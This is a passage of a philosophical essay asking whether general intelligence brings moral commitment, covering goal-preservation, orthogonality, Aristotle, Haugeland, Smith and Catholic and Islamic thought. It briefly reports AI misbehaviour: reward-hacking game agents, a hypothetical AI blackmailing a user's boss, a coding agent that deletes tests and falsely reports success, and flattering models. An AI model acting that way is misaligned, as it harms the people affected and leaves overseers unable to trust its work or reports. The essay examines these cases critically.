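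Even an agent with a single goal might give it up. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality about means does not require an agent to keep its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and knows she will lose the desire overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on Monday and stops on Tuesday, when she no longer has the goal, so she never fails to pursue a goal that she has at the time.

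A critic in a LessWrong discussion also titled *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that Marian goes wrong on Monday, when she still wants a blue wall but makes a choice that will leave her without one. This seems right if she wants the wall to be blue whatever she feels on Tuesday. But some desires depend on how we feel later, so someone who looks forward to cake tomorrow and wakes up with no appetite loses nothing by going without it.

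The same discussion gives a way to write down the difference. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, and V_t the agent's measure of value at that time. An agent could try to maximise either of these totals:

Σ V_0(s_t) or Σ V_t(s_t)

With V_0, the agent scores the whole future by the measure it has today, while with V_t it scores each moment by the measure it will have by then. Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips a day for five days, or switch to valuing pebbles. By today's measure, carrying on is worth 50 and switching is worth nothing. By its future measure, switching is worth millions if the machine is on a beach with millions of pebbles. The V_0 machine therefore protects its goal, and the V_t machine looks for one that is easy to satisfy. A machine's intelligence does not determine which design it has, and neither machine becomes more moral.

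### From revising goals to improving them

A machine that gives up the goal of making paperclips might adopt the goal of conquest instead. Reflection also leads people to different conclusions, and a gentle person can come to see pity as a weakness. Reflection would make a superintelligence safe only if it reliably led to goals that leave room for people, and Müller and Cannon do not show that it would.

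Müller and Cannon could reply that they didn't set out to show this, only that an argument for catastrophe fails. But their objection to that argument works only if reflection rules some goals out. If a mind could reflect as well as you like and still end up with almost any goal, the orthogonality thesis would be true of general intelligence, and both premises could use "intelligence" in the same sense. Häggström credits Armstrong with a helpful way to picture this, in which possible goals are places and an agent's changes of mind are a journey between them. According to the orthogonality thesis, the journey could end almost anywhere, whereas if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, it always ends in the same place. There might also be a few dozen places where it could end, some of them terrible for humans, and then a designer would have to make sure that a machine started near a good one.

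Dung thinks that Müller and Cannon have misread the thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best papers on ethics ever published and have no wish to follow them. Humans do change their final goals, so this view has to explain why they would be so different. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Hunger strikers make this doubtful, because they still feel hunger but no longer act on it.

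Dung's better suggestion is that the same reinforcement-learning methods can train a system to collect a very wide range of rewards. Game-playing systems have learned to score points by moving endlessly in circles instead of playing as their designers intended. This is good evidence that skill at a narrow task does not require a sensible goal. As Dung says, it is an open question whether a system could learn to handle the whole range of real-world problems from just any reward.

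According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton hypothesizes that learning to notice what bears on a belief and learning to notice what matters morally depend on each other. If so, removing a highly intelligent system's moral sensitivity might also remove much of its ability. That would make a wicked superintelligence harder to build, though not impossible.

Dung also mentions Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Some did, including Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, fervent Nazis who both won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Even a strong correlation would only describe people, who start with human feelings and a human upbringing, and extending it to minds that start with neither would be risky.

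### Can reason lead to morality by itself?

The hope that intelligence can lead to morality is very old. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody knowingly chooses the worse course. People overrate a pleasure because it is near, much as they misjudge the size of things at a distance, and better measurement would correct them. On this view, a mind that never made this mistake would never choose badly. But Socrates is talking about what is good for the person choosing. His argument extends to morality only if virtue is good for whoever has it, as he believed, and nobody has shown that this is true of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

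Immanuel Kant tried to base morality on reason itself. He held that you should act only on a principle that you could will everyone to follow. Someone who borrows money on a false promise to repay it relies on lenders believing such promises, but lenders would stop believing them if everyone who needed money lied. AlphaGo+++ would be in the same position if it made its opponent a promise that it meant to break. It could understand Kant's reasoning and reply that its false promise would still work because not everyone lies. Kant would call this making an exception of oneself, which he thought reason forbids. His critics say that it is unfair but not illogical.

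Müller and Cannon say Kant believed that greater rationality or intelligence brings better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. Kant cannot have meant mere cleverness, because he wrote in *Perpetual Peace* that even a nation of devils could organise a state if they had enough understanding.

Alan Gewirth's attempt is the one that computer scientists have taken up. It starts from what any agent must accept about itself, and goes roughly like this:

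1. I act for purposes that I regard as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose at all, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to take them from me.
4. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
5. Every other such agent has the same ground, so I must accept that they have the same right.

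Anyone who asserted the other steps but denied the last would contradict themselves. *Safety without alignment* (2023) concludes that Gewirth's principle binds any human or any artificial general intelligence that can reason and act with a purpose. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) translated the argument into a form that a proof-checking program could verify. According to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), this work uncovered some minor, fixable flaws.

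That is an achievement, because philosophers had long argued about whether the steps follow. But a proof checker confirms only that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions it is given. It does not establish that every agent must accept them. The main problem is the third step. I may need my freedom and want you not to interfere with it, yet not think I have a right to it. A wolf defending its kill needs the meat but makes no claim about what other wolves ought to do. An agent that never claims a right does not contradict itself by ignoring yours.

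### The clear-headed amoralist

A more general reply to all three philosophers is based on an imagined amoralist, someone who understands moral arguments as well as anybody but is completely unmoved by them. She could be a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice about honesty and cheats whenever it benefits her. Psychopaths may be real examples, but that is disputed. If such a person is possible, reasoning well about morality does not guarantee moral conduct.

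Strong internalists deny that she really judges cheating to be wrong. They say she uses the word "wrong" as others use it, without meaning it, or that she lacks the concept. Dung observes that this gives no protection against a machine that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism is compatible with such a machine and implies only that it was not making a sincere moral judgment.

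Müller and Cannon could still point out that if an unmoved mind cannot make real moral judgments, there is something it cannot grasp. It would then fall short of humans in one domain and, strictly speaking, would not be a general intelligence. But it could be better than we are at everything it needs to take control, whether or not we call it a general intelligence.

### Evolved values and added wisdom

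In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues that no real mind could consist of a single goal and a separate intelligence, because it would have too much to consider. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess has some 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A mind needs some way to tell which few possibilities deserve attention, and in Heylighen's view it uses its values to do this. An animal spits out a bitter berry because evolution has given it a dislike of the taste, so it doesn't need to calculate the effects of poison. Humans have many such built-in preferences, which often conflict, and the conflict stops any one of them from being taken to extremes.

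Heylighen thinks language models pick up a similar mixture of values from human writing. He expects that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would look for plausible plans, and he puts the probability that it would suggest using human flesh at zero.

This is a strong argument against a machine that works out every step from a single formula, but a weaker one for the claim that intelligence brings decent values. A preference can narrow a search without being moral, as when a burglar sees at a glance which windows are worth trying. Heylighen himself imagines an AI that tries to save its user's job by looking for material with which to blackmail the boss. He expects safeguards in training to prevent this. A model would not need them if learning what is plausible from human writing were enough to make its plans ethical, but that writing contains plenty of blackmail.

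Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, holds that intelligence does not include wisdom and that engineers will have to add it. He defines intelligence as accepting a goal and working towards it, and wisdom as questioning whether anyone should be pursuing the goal at all. In his example, a coding agent told to clean up a software project deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. The project looks tidier, but without the tests nobody can tell when it breaks.

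Chang considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would avoid such blunders without any addition. He replies that more skill at reaching a fixed goal doesn't give a system the authority to question that goal, and he appeals to the orthogonality thesis. That appeal will not persuade Müller and Cannon, who dispute the thesis for general intelligence. The coding example can also be read another way. A good programmer would have kept the tests because she understood what her employer meant by "clean up", and that understanding looks like ordinary intelligence. Chang's better evidence is that models still flatter users and use tools unsafely, even though they have become far more capable. But this shows only that greater ability has not removed these faults so far, and Chang grants that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom is not sharp.

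"Wisdom must be installed, not deduced," Chang writes. He proposes a software layer that would make a system settle three matters before it acts: how far into the future to count consequences, whose interests to include, and which losses nobody could undo. The layer would pass hard cases to people with legitimate authority, so the machine would not have to work out for itself which goals are worth having. Chang admits that such authority can be hard to identify when wrongdoers have taken over an institution. He has not yet given formulas for the layer or tested it.

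## Intelligence as judgment that includes moral commitment

Chang wants engineers to add wisdom to systems that are already intelligent. Some philosophers think this order is wrong because a mind that cares about nothing does not fully understand what it is thinking about, and so has at best part of intelligence.

Suppose a hospital's emergency department wants to see as many patients as possible within four hours of their arrival, and a program decides who goes next. When a doctor becomes free, two people are waiting. A woman with a sprained wrist has been there for three hours and fifty minutes. A man with stomach pain has been there for four hours and ten minutes, and in the last half hour he has turned grey and gone quiet. If the doctor sees the woman now, the department's score goes up by one. Seeing the man adds nothing, however much longer he waits, because he has already missed the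 deadline. The program therefore calls the woman, although a good nurse would have called the man.

### Cleverness and practical wisdom

The program has something like what Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, calls cleverness, the ability to achieve a goal, whatever the goal is. He thinks cleverness deserves praise when the goal is noble and is "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. Cleverness is very close to instrumental intelligence. Practical wisdom requires it too, since a nurse who wanted to help the man but couldn't work out how to get him a doctor would be of little use to him.

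A manager might run the queue himself and get a bonus for a good score. Aristotle allows that a clever bad man can deliberate correctly, in the sense that he works out how to get what he wants, but says that what he gets is a great evil. To deliberate well in the full sense, a person has to reach something good through sound reasoning and in reasonable time. A nurse who called the man only because she had misread the list would not have deliberated well either, because her reasoning was unsound.

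Aristotle also argues that practical wisdom is not a skill. A pianist who plays a wrong note on purpose is a better pianist than one who can't help it, but a nurse who deliberately leaves the sicker patient waiting is no wiser than one who does it by mistake, and if anything she is worse. A critic could answer that she has the same ability as a good nurse and is misusing it. The example shows that we don't call people wise for ability alone, but it leaves open whether the bad nurse lacks any ability.

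Aristotle's account of vice is meant to show that she does. Reasoning about what to do starts from a view of what is best, such as "whoever would suffer most from waiting should go first", and then needs a particular fact, such as "this man would suffer most". Aristotle holds that only a good person can see the starting point clearly, because wickedness "perverts us" and deceives us about it. Pleasure and pain spoil only some kinds of judgment. A greedy man can still see that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but he stops seeing certain ends as reasons to act.

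So the manager and the nurse see the scene differently before either chooses what to do. The manager notices that the patient with the wrist injury is about to go over four hours of waiting. He could describe the man's colour if someone asked, but it doesn't stand out to him as a reason to act.

Hume would say that the manager and the nurse see the same grey face, but only the nurse wants to help. If the manager were paid for preventing deaths, he would soon notice grey faces too. This is a good reply when someone can say in advance which facts matter. But each bonus makes him notice only one more kind of thing, so he may still miss a girl with a bruised arm who won't explain it while her boyfriend is in the room. A bonus for doing whatever is best for the patients would cover everything, but to earn it he would have to tell what is best for them, and Aristotle thinks he can't. Hume and Aristotle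 ultimately disagree about whether there is a truth about what is best that the manager is missing, or whether he just has different interests from the nurse.

Aristotle also says that nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom, which looks circular, since practical wisdom already requires goodness. His way out is that people are born with dispositions such as courage, which are hurtful without reason, like a strong body stumbling about without sight. Character and wisdom then mature together. (Aquinas took up much of this account in his theory of the intellect, and MacIntyre uses it to explain how people learn to reason within practices.)

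None of this makes the theorem-proving system unintelligent. Aristotle thought that Thales and Anaxagoras knew remarkable and difficult things but were ignorant of what was good for them. He also noticed that young men can be excellent mathematicians, but that nobody expects them to be practically wise, because that takes long experience of particular cases. He suggested that in subjects that depend on experience, the young have no conviction and "merely use the proper language". People suspect something similar of a language model that writes well about cruelty. But a model has read about far more patients than any nurse will meet, and Aristotle had no reason to consider whether reading on that scale could substitute for experience.

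### Why Haugeland thought that computers understand nothing

The American philosopher John Haugeland made a more sweeping complaint in 1979, when he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn" (quoted in Lemelin, 2025, *Haugeland's understanding*). He was writing about understanding ordinary language. To understand "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", you have to know that people hang up wet raincoats to drip. To follow a detective story, you have to keep several possible plots in mind. Some stories make sense only to a reader who knows what it is to feel ashamed. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, mentions his example of an embarrassing incident, which a translator could not put into German without understanding why it was embarrassing.

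Computers in 1979 could not do any of this reliably. Lemelin accepts that language models can now handle the raincoat and the detective story, and that their command of language looks equivalent to a human's in many respects. But he holds that they still don't understand, because they don't care.

Haugeland explained the connection between caring and understanding in an interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). The word "urgent" on a patient's wristband is about his condition only because the staff use it that way. It borrows its meaning from them, and Haugeland wanted to know how anything could have meaning that was not borrowed. His answer goes roughly like this:

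1. A thought is about a thing only if it can be wrong about that thing.
2. It can be wrong only if there is a standard it ought to meet, and the thing itself determines whether it does.
3. A thinker must hold the thought to that standard, by noticing when it conflicts with what they find and refusing to ignore the conflict.
4. Only a thinker to whom it matters whether they are right will do this.

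Suppose the man's notes say "indigestion". When he turns grey, the nurse sees that the diagnosis no longer fits and stops relying on it. A program could store "indigestion" in one field and "grey" in another and never resolve the conflict between them.

Haugeland's own example was science. A theory rules out certain results, but an experiment may produce one of them anyway, and a person who didn't mind the conflict could not be a scientist. Scientists usually resolve the conflict by doing more work. Occasionally nothing works, and responsibility then requires them to be prepared to give up the whole theory. In the hospital, the equivalent would be a nurse who decides that the four-hour target itself is wrong and tells the people who set it.

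The third step is the doubtful one. A frog that snaps at a black pellet has mistaken it for a fly, and this counts as a mistake because the reflex evolved for catching flies. Nobody had to care about accuracy for that standard to exist, and training might give a program a standard in much the same way. Haugeland could reply that the frog never finds out that it was wrong and would not mind if it did, so it has at most a primitive kind of meaning. That seems true, but it implies that meaning comes in degrees, and a system that checks and corrects its own work may have much more of it than the frog.

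AI systems have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, which is surprising if discovery requires someone who cares about contradictions. Perhaps these systems do care, in some thin sense, or perhaps the caring was done by the people who built the training methods and the proof checkers that reject faulty steps. A defender of Haugeland would prefer the second explanation, but would then have to concede that a machine can do much of what he considered scientific work while people do the caring.

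Haugeland's argument also does not show that understanding requires moral commitment. If he is right, a machine that understands must care about something, but it does not follow that it must care about other people. A poisoner satisfies all four steps, because he cares very much whether he has the dose right and will give up his theory of arsenic if he finds that it is mistaken.

### Smith on reckoning and judgment

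Brian Cantwell Smith, who was strongly influenced by Haugeland, tried to close this gap. The talk summary *Reckoning and Judgment* (Smith, 2019) describes reckoning and judgment as two kinds of intelligence. Computers excel at reckoning, or calculation. Judgment must be ethically committed, dispassionate and appropriate to the situation.

*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes at length from Smith's book on the subject. For Smith, judgment requires telling appearance from reality and treating an object as something that exists whatever anyone says about it. It also requires deference, which means that the thinker revises a description when it doesn't match the world. A reckoning system produces descriptions that people can interpret as being about the world, but it doesn't hold those descriptions accountable to the world.

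In Smith's example, a computer is about to copy a file to a USB stick when a trickster swaps the stick for his own. The computer copies the file to the new stick because it cannot distinguish the original stick from "whatever is in the drive". Similarly, a hospital program may send the patient in bed 6 to surgery after a porter has moved the patients round. The nurse knows that the operation is for the man, wherever his bed is. The program could scan wristbands, but then it would send whoever was wearing his wristband. People also rely on signs such as faces and names, and twins can fool them. But Smith thinks people also have the idea that there is a right man behind the signs, and a practice of going to some trouble to find him.

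For Smith, this is already an ethical matter. He rejects the usual division in which reason is neutral and all commitment comes from emotion. To think about the man himself rather than an entry in a queue, the nurse must give up her description of him when it doesn't match what he is really like, even if the description is convenient. Understanding someone accurately is a way of doing justice to him, so Smith compares judgment to Aristotle's practical wisdom and says that it involves prudence and "even virtue".

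This view is attractive, and it describes a good nurse well. I would not want it to describe a bad nurse too, but it also fits a poisoner who defers carefully to the facts about his victim, including the fact that the victim wants to live.

Smith could answer that the poisoner registers this fact without seeing it as a reason to stop. But that is Aristotle's claim about vice, and Smith can't defend it by appealing to deference to the facts, so it needs a separate defence. Keer raises a related doubt about the book, some of which seems to describe a specific mechanism and some a broad vision. She finds it hard to tell how its account of objects is supposed to lead to justice and humanity.

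### The forecast of 2019 and the systems of 2026

Smith also predicted that AI would produce "world-changing reckoning systems", but he thought nothing in AI as people then conceived it came close to what judgment requires. The first wave of AI, which dominated the field until the 1980s, applied logical rules to symbols and assumed that the world comes neatly divided into objects. Hauser, in a review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions that such a program might recommend boiling a patient's kidney to cure an infection. The second wave, which includes deep learning, finds weak statistical patterns across huge numbers of variables. Smith thought this captured much more of the world's detail, but still counted it as reckoning. He considered research on robots and bodies important but insufficient, because being in contact with a USB stick is not the same as knowing which stick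 it is. According to *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* (Schrier, 2021), he also thought that more data and computing power would not produce judgment.

The prediction about reckoning was right, but the one about judgment is harder to assess. Schrier illustrated the latter by saying that no existing algorithm would balk at an impossible input or express moral outrage at an outcome. Today's chatbots do both. They point out false assumptions, refuse some requests on moral grounds and say why. The program in the emergency department is a simple optimiser, and a leading language model would very probably do better. Given the description of the two patients above, it would pick the man and warn that his condition might be an emergency. However, whoever wrote that description had already noticed that he was grey and quiet, which is a familiar problem with tests of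 moral competence.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reviewed research that traces how models produce their answers internally. They conclude that models do more than tally which words occur together, and that their internal structures can usefully be compared with human understanding of concepts, facts and principles, though models also differ profoundly from people. This counts against any claim that such systems merely shuffle symbols, but it does not show that they are committed to getting things right.

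So if Smith's forecast was about what machines would do, much of it has proved wrong. If it was about what underlies their behaviour, it may still be true, but then it is hard to say what would have refuted it.

### Brilliant and wicked

The most obvious objection to all three philosophers is that wicked people can be brilliant. It would be odd, for example, to call a hospital's best surgeon unintelligent because he takes bribes to move patients up the waiting list.

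For Aristotle, a corrupt surgeon keeps his skill, his cleverness and any mathematics he knows, and vice damages only his judgment about how to use them. Haugeland can also count the surgeon as intelligent, because the surgeon cares whether he has removed the whole tumour. But a machine could then meet Haugeland's standard and be as corrupt as the surgeon.

The surgeon is a harder case for Smith. In his talk, judgment and reckoning are two kinds of intelligence, so the surgeon can have plenty of reckoning and too little judgment. In his book, though, he reserves the term "genuine intelligence" for systems capable of judgment. He could say that the surgeon is capable of judgment but fails to use it, since judgment is an ideal that people often fall short of. Hauser complains that Smith says little about such failures, and points out that people were racist and sexist long before algorithms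 were. If the capacity for judgment is enough, Smith needs to explain how we know that someone who never exercises it has it.

### A new label for wisdom

Another critic might say that people already call what the nurse has "wisdom", and that calling it intelligence changes nothing about the program.

Lemelin has the best reply on Haugeland's behalf. The objection rests on what he calls an additive view, in which understanding and caring are separate components and a person is a language model with a conscience on top. He prefers a transformative view, adapted from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who argues that reason changes what human perception is and isn't merely added to animal perception. Likewise, caring would change the nature of everything else a mind does. On this view, only the nurse is thinking about a man, even though the program may also put him first.

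A common answer to this argument is that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Lemelin replies that a capacity which produces the same results is not necessarily the same capacity. That is true in general, but it doesn't show that these two capacities differ. The reply would be more convincing if the lack of caring led to failures that anyone could recognise as stupid. At the time of the boiled kidney example, it seemed to. Machines have since acquired a good deal of common sense without any obvious sign that they have started to care, so it now seems more likely that common sense can be separated from caring.

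The reply is still partly right. If the program's task is "run this department well" rather than "raise this score", a system that can't tell what is good for patients will do it badly, and nobody would call that only a failure of wisdom. How much moral understanding intelligence involves may therefore depend on how broad a task we have in mind.

### Can anyone test for judgment?

The last objection is a dilemma. If judgment shows in behaviour, engineers can train machines to behave that way, and a machine may one day show as much judgment as the nurse. If it doesn't show in behaviour, no test could reveal that a machine lacks it or that the nurse has it.

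Smith can accept the first possibility. Schrier notes that Smith never ruled out artificial judgment in principle. Smith denied only that existing approaches lead to it. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) is more hopeful and suggests that with enough time "we might make computers give a damn". Haugeland was "quite confident" that computing machines could not care in this way. He argued that a person can distinguish what she has been told to do from what she ought to do, while a computer cannot refuse to run its highest-priority program.

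Suppose a language model in charge of the queue ignores the target and calls the man. Haugeland would say that its training had just given it a rule that outranks the target. But someone could say the same of the nurse, whose parents and teachers trained her. Haugeland called that suggestion "absurd, and even vile", which states his view strongly but doesn't argue for it. His better answer appeals to a readiness to give up the whole framework. The nurse can question her own training and conclude that some of it was wrong. A model can write the same criticism of its training, so the difference, if there is one, must be whether it would stand by the criticism when it stood to lose something by doing so.

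Researchers could therefore look beyond a single conversation. They could watch what a system does over months, when nobody has described the situation for it and acting morally conflicts with its target. They could also examine its internal workings, as Beckmann and Queloz do, to find out whether it called the man because he was in danger or because of some accidental feature of his notes. Neither method would prove that a system cares, and nobody yet knows what caring would look like inside a model. But both weaken the second half of the dilemma, because two systems that give identical answers can still differ in ways researchers can detect.

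Dumouchel (2019), in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, looks at the system's situation instead. A human being is in one place at a time and has to live with the results of her actions there, so what she knows concerns her personally. The artificial systems he describes are not involved in this way. He attributes this to how people have chosen to build them, and leaves open whether future systems could be different. But having something to lose would not be enough for moral commitment, since the manager calls the woman because he has his bonus to lose.

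In the meantime, Smith recommended keeping human judgment in the process whenever people use reckoning systems. This is sensible advice for the man in the waiting room if the nurse does the judging, but it helps him less if the manager does, since the four-hour target was also a human choice.

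## Intellect in Catholic and Islamic thought

Smith could not show why a mind committed to getting things right must also care about people. Many Catholic and Muslim thinkers explain the connection through their belief that God is the source of both truth and goodness, and gave people an intellect so that they could find both. On this view, someone who uses a brilliant mind only to get rich is misusing it.

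### Seeing and working out

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who adapted much of Aristotle for the Church, described two ways the intellect works. *Ratio* is step-by-step reasoning, and *intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth. If you know that Anna is taller than Ben and that Ben is taller than Carla, you use *ratio* to conclude that Anna is taller than Carla, and *intellectus* to see that this must be so. A rule about tall people would not help someone who couldn't see it, because they would still have to see that the rule applied to these three. Reasoning has to start from something a person simply sees, and it ends when they see the conclusion too. Aquinas compared reasoning to moving and understanding to being at rest.

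Aquinas thought that reasoning about what to do begins in the same way, with the grasp that one should do good and avoid evil, so goodness is part of his account of the intellect. Grasping this principle does not guarantee that clever people behave well. A poisoner can agree that he should pursue what is good and think that his victim's money is good. Aquinas would say that the poisoner has an intellect and is misusing it. The Vatican likewise regards rationality as part of human nature "whether exercised well or poorly", so the brilliant but corrupt surgeon is less of a problem for Catholics than for Smith.

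The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* follows Aquinas in treating ratio and intellectus as modes of one intelligence, so a machine could not simply have ratio without intellectus. A proof checker might seem to have only ratio, because it applies rules to symbols and does not see why the conclusion must be true. Language models also fit the contrast badly, because they often produce an answer without steps a person could follow, which looks more like insight than calculation. That resemblance does not show that they have intellectus, which means seeing that something is true, since a lucky guess can be just as quick.

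### The Vatican's case

*Antiqua et Nova*, which Pope Francis approved and the Vatican published in January 2025, complains that people use "intelligence" of humans and machines as if it meant the same thing. In AI, according to the document, the word has the functional meaning behind Turing's test, in which only the responses count. In the document's account of human beings, intelligence belongs to the whole person, and being rational includes loving, choosing and desiring as well as knowing.

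The argument for this starts with the body. Catholics believe that spirit and matter form a single nature in each person, and that the mind does not normally come to know things without the body. People also learn with and from one another. They want to know why things are as they are, even when the answer is no use to them, and the Vatican thinks this desire ultimately leads to God. Intelligence "in its fullest sense" includes savouring what is true, good and beautiful. Some of the examples are everyday ones, such as an artisan who sees a form in a piece of material that others miss, or a friend who knows the right word to say. Other parts of the argument depend on faith, above all the statement that divine love shapes true intelligence.

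Some of the Vatican's claims about what AI lacks describe the systems of early 2025. It calls them typically narrow, built for limited tasks such as translating languages or predicting a storm's path. That description is out of date, since a single model can now write software, prove theorems and give moral advice. The Vatican also says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" or establish authentic relationships. The word "currently" leaves open the possibility that AI could later replicate discernment.

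Other claims apply to future AI as well as today's. The Vatican says that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that it is "fundamentally confined to a logical-mathematical framework". A model learns from records of other people's experiences, while a person's judgment develops from her own. The Vatican adds that no device working only with data can match what people learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. Ten years of excellent moral advice from a machine would cast doubt on the claim about discernment, but the Vatican could still deny that the machine was thinking.

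The claim about the logical-mathematical framework is the weakest of these. The Vatican notes that most current systems rely on statistical inference rather than logical deduction. This can be consistent with the claim, since statistics is also mathematics, but a framework that includes statistics excludes very little. For example, knowing that a weather model is purely mathematical doesn't help anyone predict which storms it will miss. The Vatican would need a separate argument about what thought is to show that mathematics cannot produce it.

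The point about bodies is stronger, but for a Catholic it can show only that a machine lacks human intelligence, not that it lacks every kind of intelligence. Aquinas believed in angels, which have intellects but no bodies. The Vatican comes fairly close to this view when it concludes that people should see AI as a product of human intelligence and not as an artificial form of it.

The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) made AI the subject of an encyclical, a letter from the pope himself that carries more authority than a note from two departments. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the letter on industry and labour that began modern Catholic social teaching. The date suggests a comparison between AI and nineteenth-century factories. The full title gives the subject as "safeguarding the human person in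 the time of artificial intelligence", which makes protecting people the main concern, ahead of defining intelligence.

### What *'aql* means

The Arabic word for intellect, *'aql*, comes from a verb for tying up a camel. Some Muslim scholars explained that the intellect similarly holds the soul back from what is harmful or evil.

The theologian Al-Ghazali, in *Ihya' 'Uloom al-Din*, his great work on the religious life from around 1100, thought that people disagreed about the definition of *'aql* because they had forgotten that the word has several meanings. He listed four:

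1. The capacity that distinguishes people from other animals and prepares them to grasp theoretical subjects.
2. The self-evident knowledge that appears even in small children, such as that two is more than one, or that nobody can be in two places at once.
3. Knowledge gained from experience.
4. The power to foresee how an action will end and to subdue the appetite for immediate pleasure.

Al-Ghazali called the first meaning the foundation of the others and the fourth their "final fruit and ultimate aim". Müller and Cannon argue that participants in today's AI debate switch between two meanings of "intelligence", a problem Al-Ghazali would probably have recognised.

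The theorem-proving system in the story does well on the second and third meanings if only its answers count. For the first meaning, Al-Ghazali says that a person who is fast asleep still has an intellect, just as a polished mirror can reflect images because of what it is. He would therefore not accept a list of things the system has done as proof that it has an intellect. The Vatican reasons similarly about human dignity, which it says an unconscious person keeps in full.

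The fourth meaning ties the intellect to moral restraint, but foreseeing consequences and putting off pleasures do not by themselves make a person moral, since a patient swindler does both. Al-Ghazali's definition excludes the swindler because he believes that the consequences include God's judgment after death, so a person who cheats his way to a fortune has planned badly. Eloquence is not evidence of intelligence by this standard, whether it comes from a person or a chatbot. Al-Ghazali quotes a saying attributed to the Prophet Muhammad that calls an obedient person intelligent, however shabby he looks, and a disobedient one ignorant, even if his speech is "sharp and fluent".

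Al-Ghazali also thought that everyone is born with knowledge of God, and that learning brings it out, as digging brings up water already in the ground. For him, using the intellect well therefore means remembering God.

Two scholars in Malaysia, Muammar and Azlan (2025), apply this tradition to machines in *The Question of Intelligence in the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, published in a University of Malaya journal. They follow Al-Ghazali in holding that "intellect", "heart", "soul" and "spirit" are four names for one spiritual entity in its different functions. They also draw on the Malaysian philosopher Syed Muhammad Naquib al-Attas, who defined *'aql* as a spiritual substance by which the soul tells truth from falsity. On this view, the brain is where the substance works, but it is not the substance itself.

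They conclude that machines are intelligent only metaphorically, just as an aeroplane flies only metaphorically, because a bird flies by its own will while a plane needs a pilot and fuel. This comparison may weaken their case. Birds also need fuel, in the form of food, and most people would say that planes really do fly. The word "fly" has come to cover what birds and planes have in common, and the meaning of "intelligent" may be widening in the same way.

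Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, puts more weight on the heart, *qalb*. The Qur'an speaks of people who "have hearts with which they do not understand", and in Islamic theology a person both understands and tells right from wrong with the heart. Abdelnour thinks that modern Europeans separated these two abilities and then built machines based only on the one they had kept. He infers that AI, having no such heart, cannot truly understand anything, however well it imitates the mind.

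### Can reason find good and evil by itself?

Muslim theologians have never agreed on how much of morality the intellect can discover. *Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026) compares the main schools of *kalām*, the branch of Islamic theology that proceeds by argument. The Mu'tazilites held that acts are good or evil in themselves, that any sound, mature intellect can recognise an obvious injustice, and that revelation then makes these qualities clearer. The Ash'arites replied that good is what God commands and evil is what God forbids, so people have to learn both from revelation. The Māturīdīs took a middle position, holding that reason can discover God's existence and some moral truths but needs revelation for full guidance.

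If the Mu'tazilites are right, a system that sees nothing wrong with tormenting a dog has a fault in its reasoning, much as it would if it could not see that two is more than one. A system without that fault would see the wrong but, like the clear-headed amoralist, might torment the dog anyway. If the Ash'arites are right, a mind could reason perfectly and still not know that cruelty was wrong, because nobody had told it what God commands. On this one point they are close to Hume, who also thought that reason alone could not supply morality.

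Language models have almost certainly trained on the Qur'an and a good deal of commentary. Al-Ghazali, an Ash'arite, compared the intellect to an eye and revelation to sunlight, which does not help a blind man. He wrote that people without keen insight grasp only the "husks" of religion. A critic of AI could say the same of a model that quotes scripture accurately, but would still have to explain how to distinguish grasping the husks from understanding the religion.

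### What a secular reader could accept

Much of this does not depend on believing in God. An atheist can agree that people's understanding grows out of their bodies and friendships, and that curiosity is part of intelligence even when it is useless. Self-control also seems reasonable to include. Many secular philosophers think, like the Mu'tazilites, that reason can recognise an injustice.

According to Canopy Forum's *What distinguishes humans from AI robots*, the Mu'tazilite theologian 'Abd al-Jabbar required a morally responsible being to be able, knowing, perceiving, living and willing, whatever it was ultimately made of. A secular reader could apply this list to a machine, though "living" would exclude everything we have built so far unless the word were defined very broadly.

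The claim that the intellect is immaterial is harder to classify, because Aquinas argued for it without appealing to scripture. The eye sees particular triangles, but the intellect grasps what all triangles have in common, and he thought no bodily organ could do that. Al-Attas also treated grasping such universals as a mark of the intellect. Aquinas's argument was more persuasive before computers could sort triangles they had never seen. A defender can reply that the computer sorts them without grasping what a triangle is, but this assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

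Muammar and Azlan rely on revelation much more openly. They hold that neither the senses nor reason alone can discover the nature of the intellect, though both can support what revelation teaches about it. Someone who does not accept the Qur'an as revelation has little reason to accept this part of their argument.

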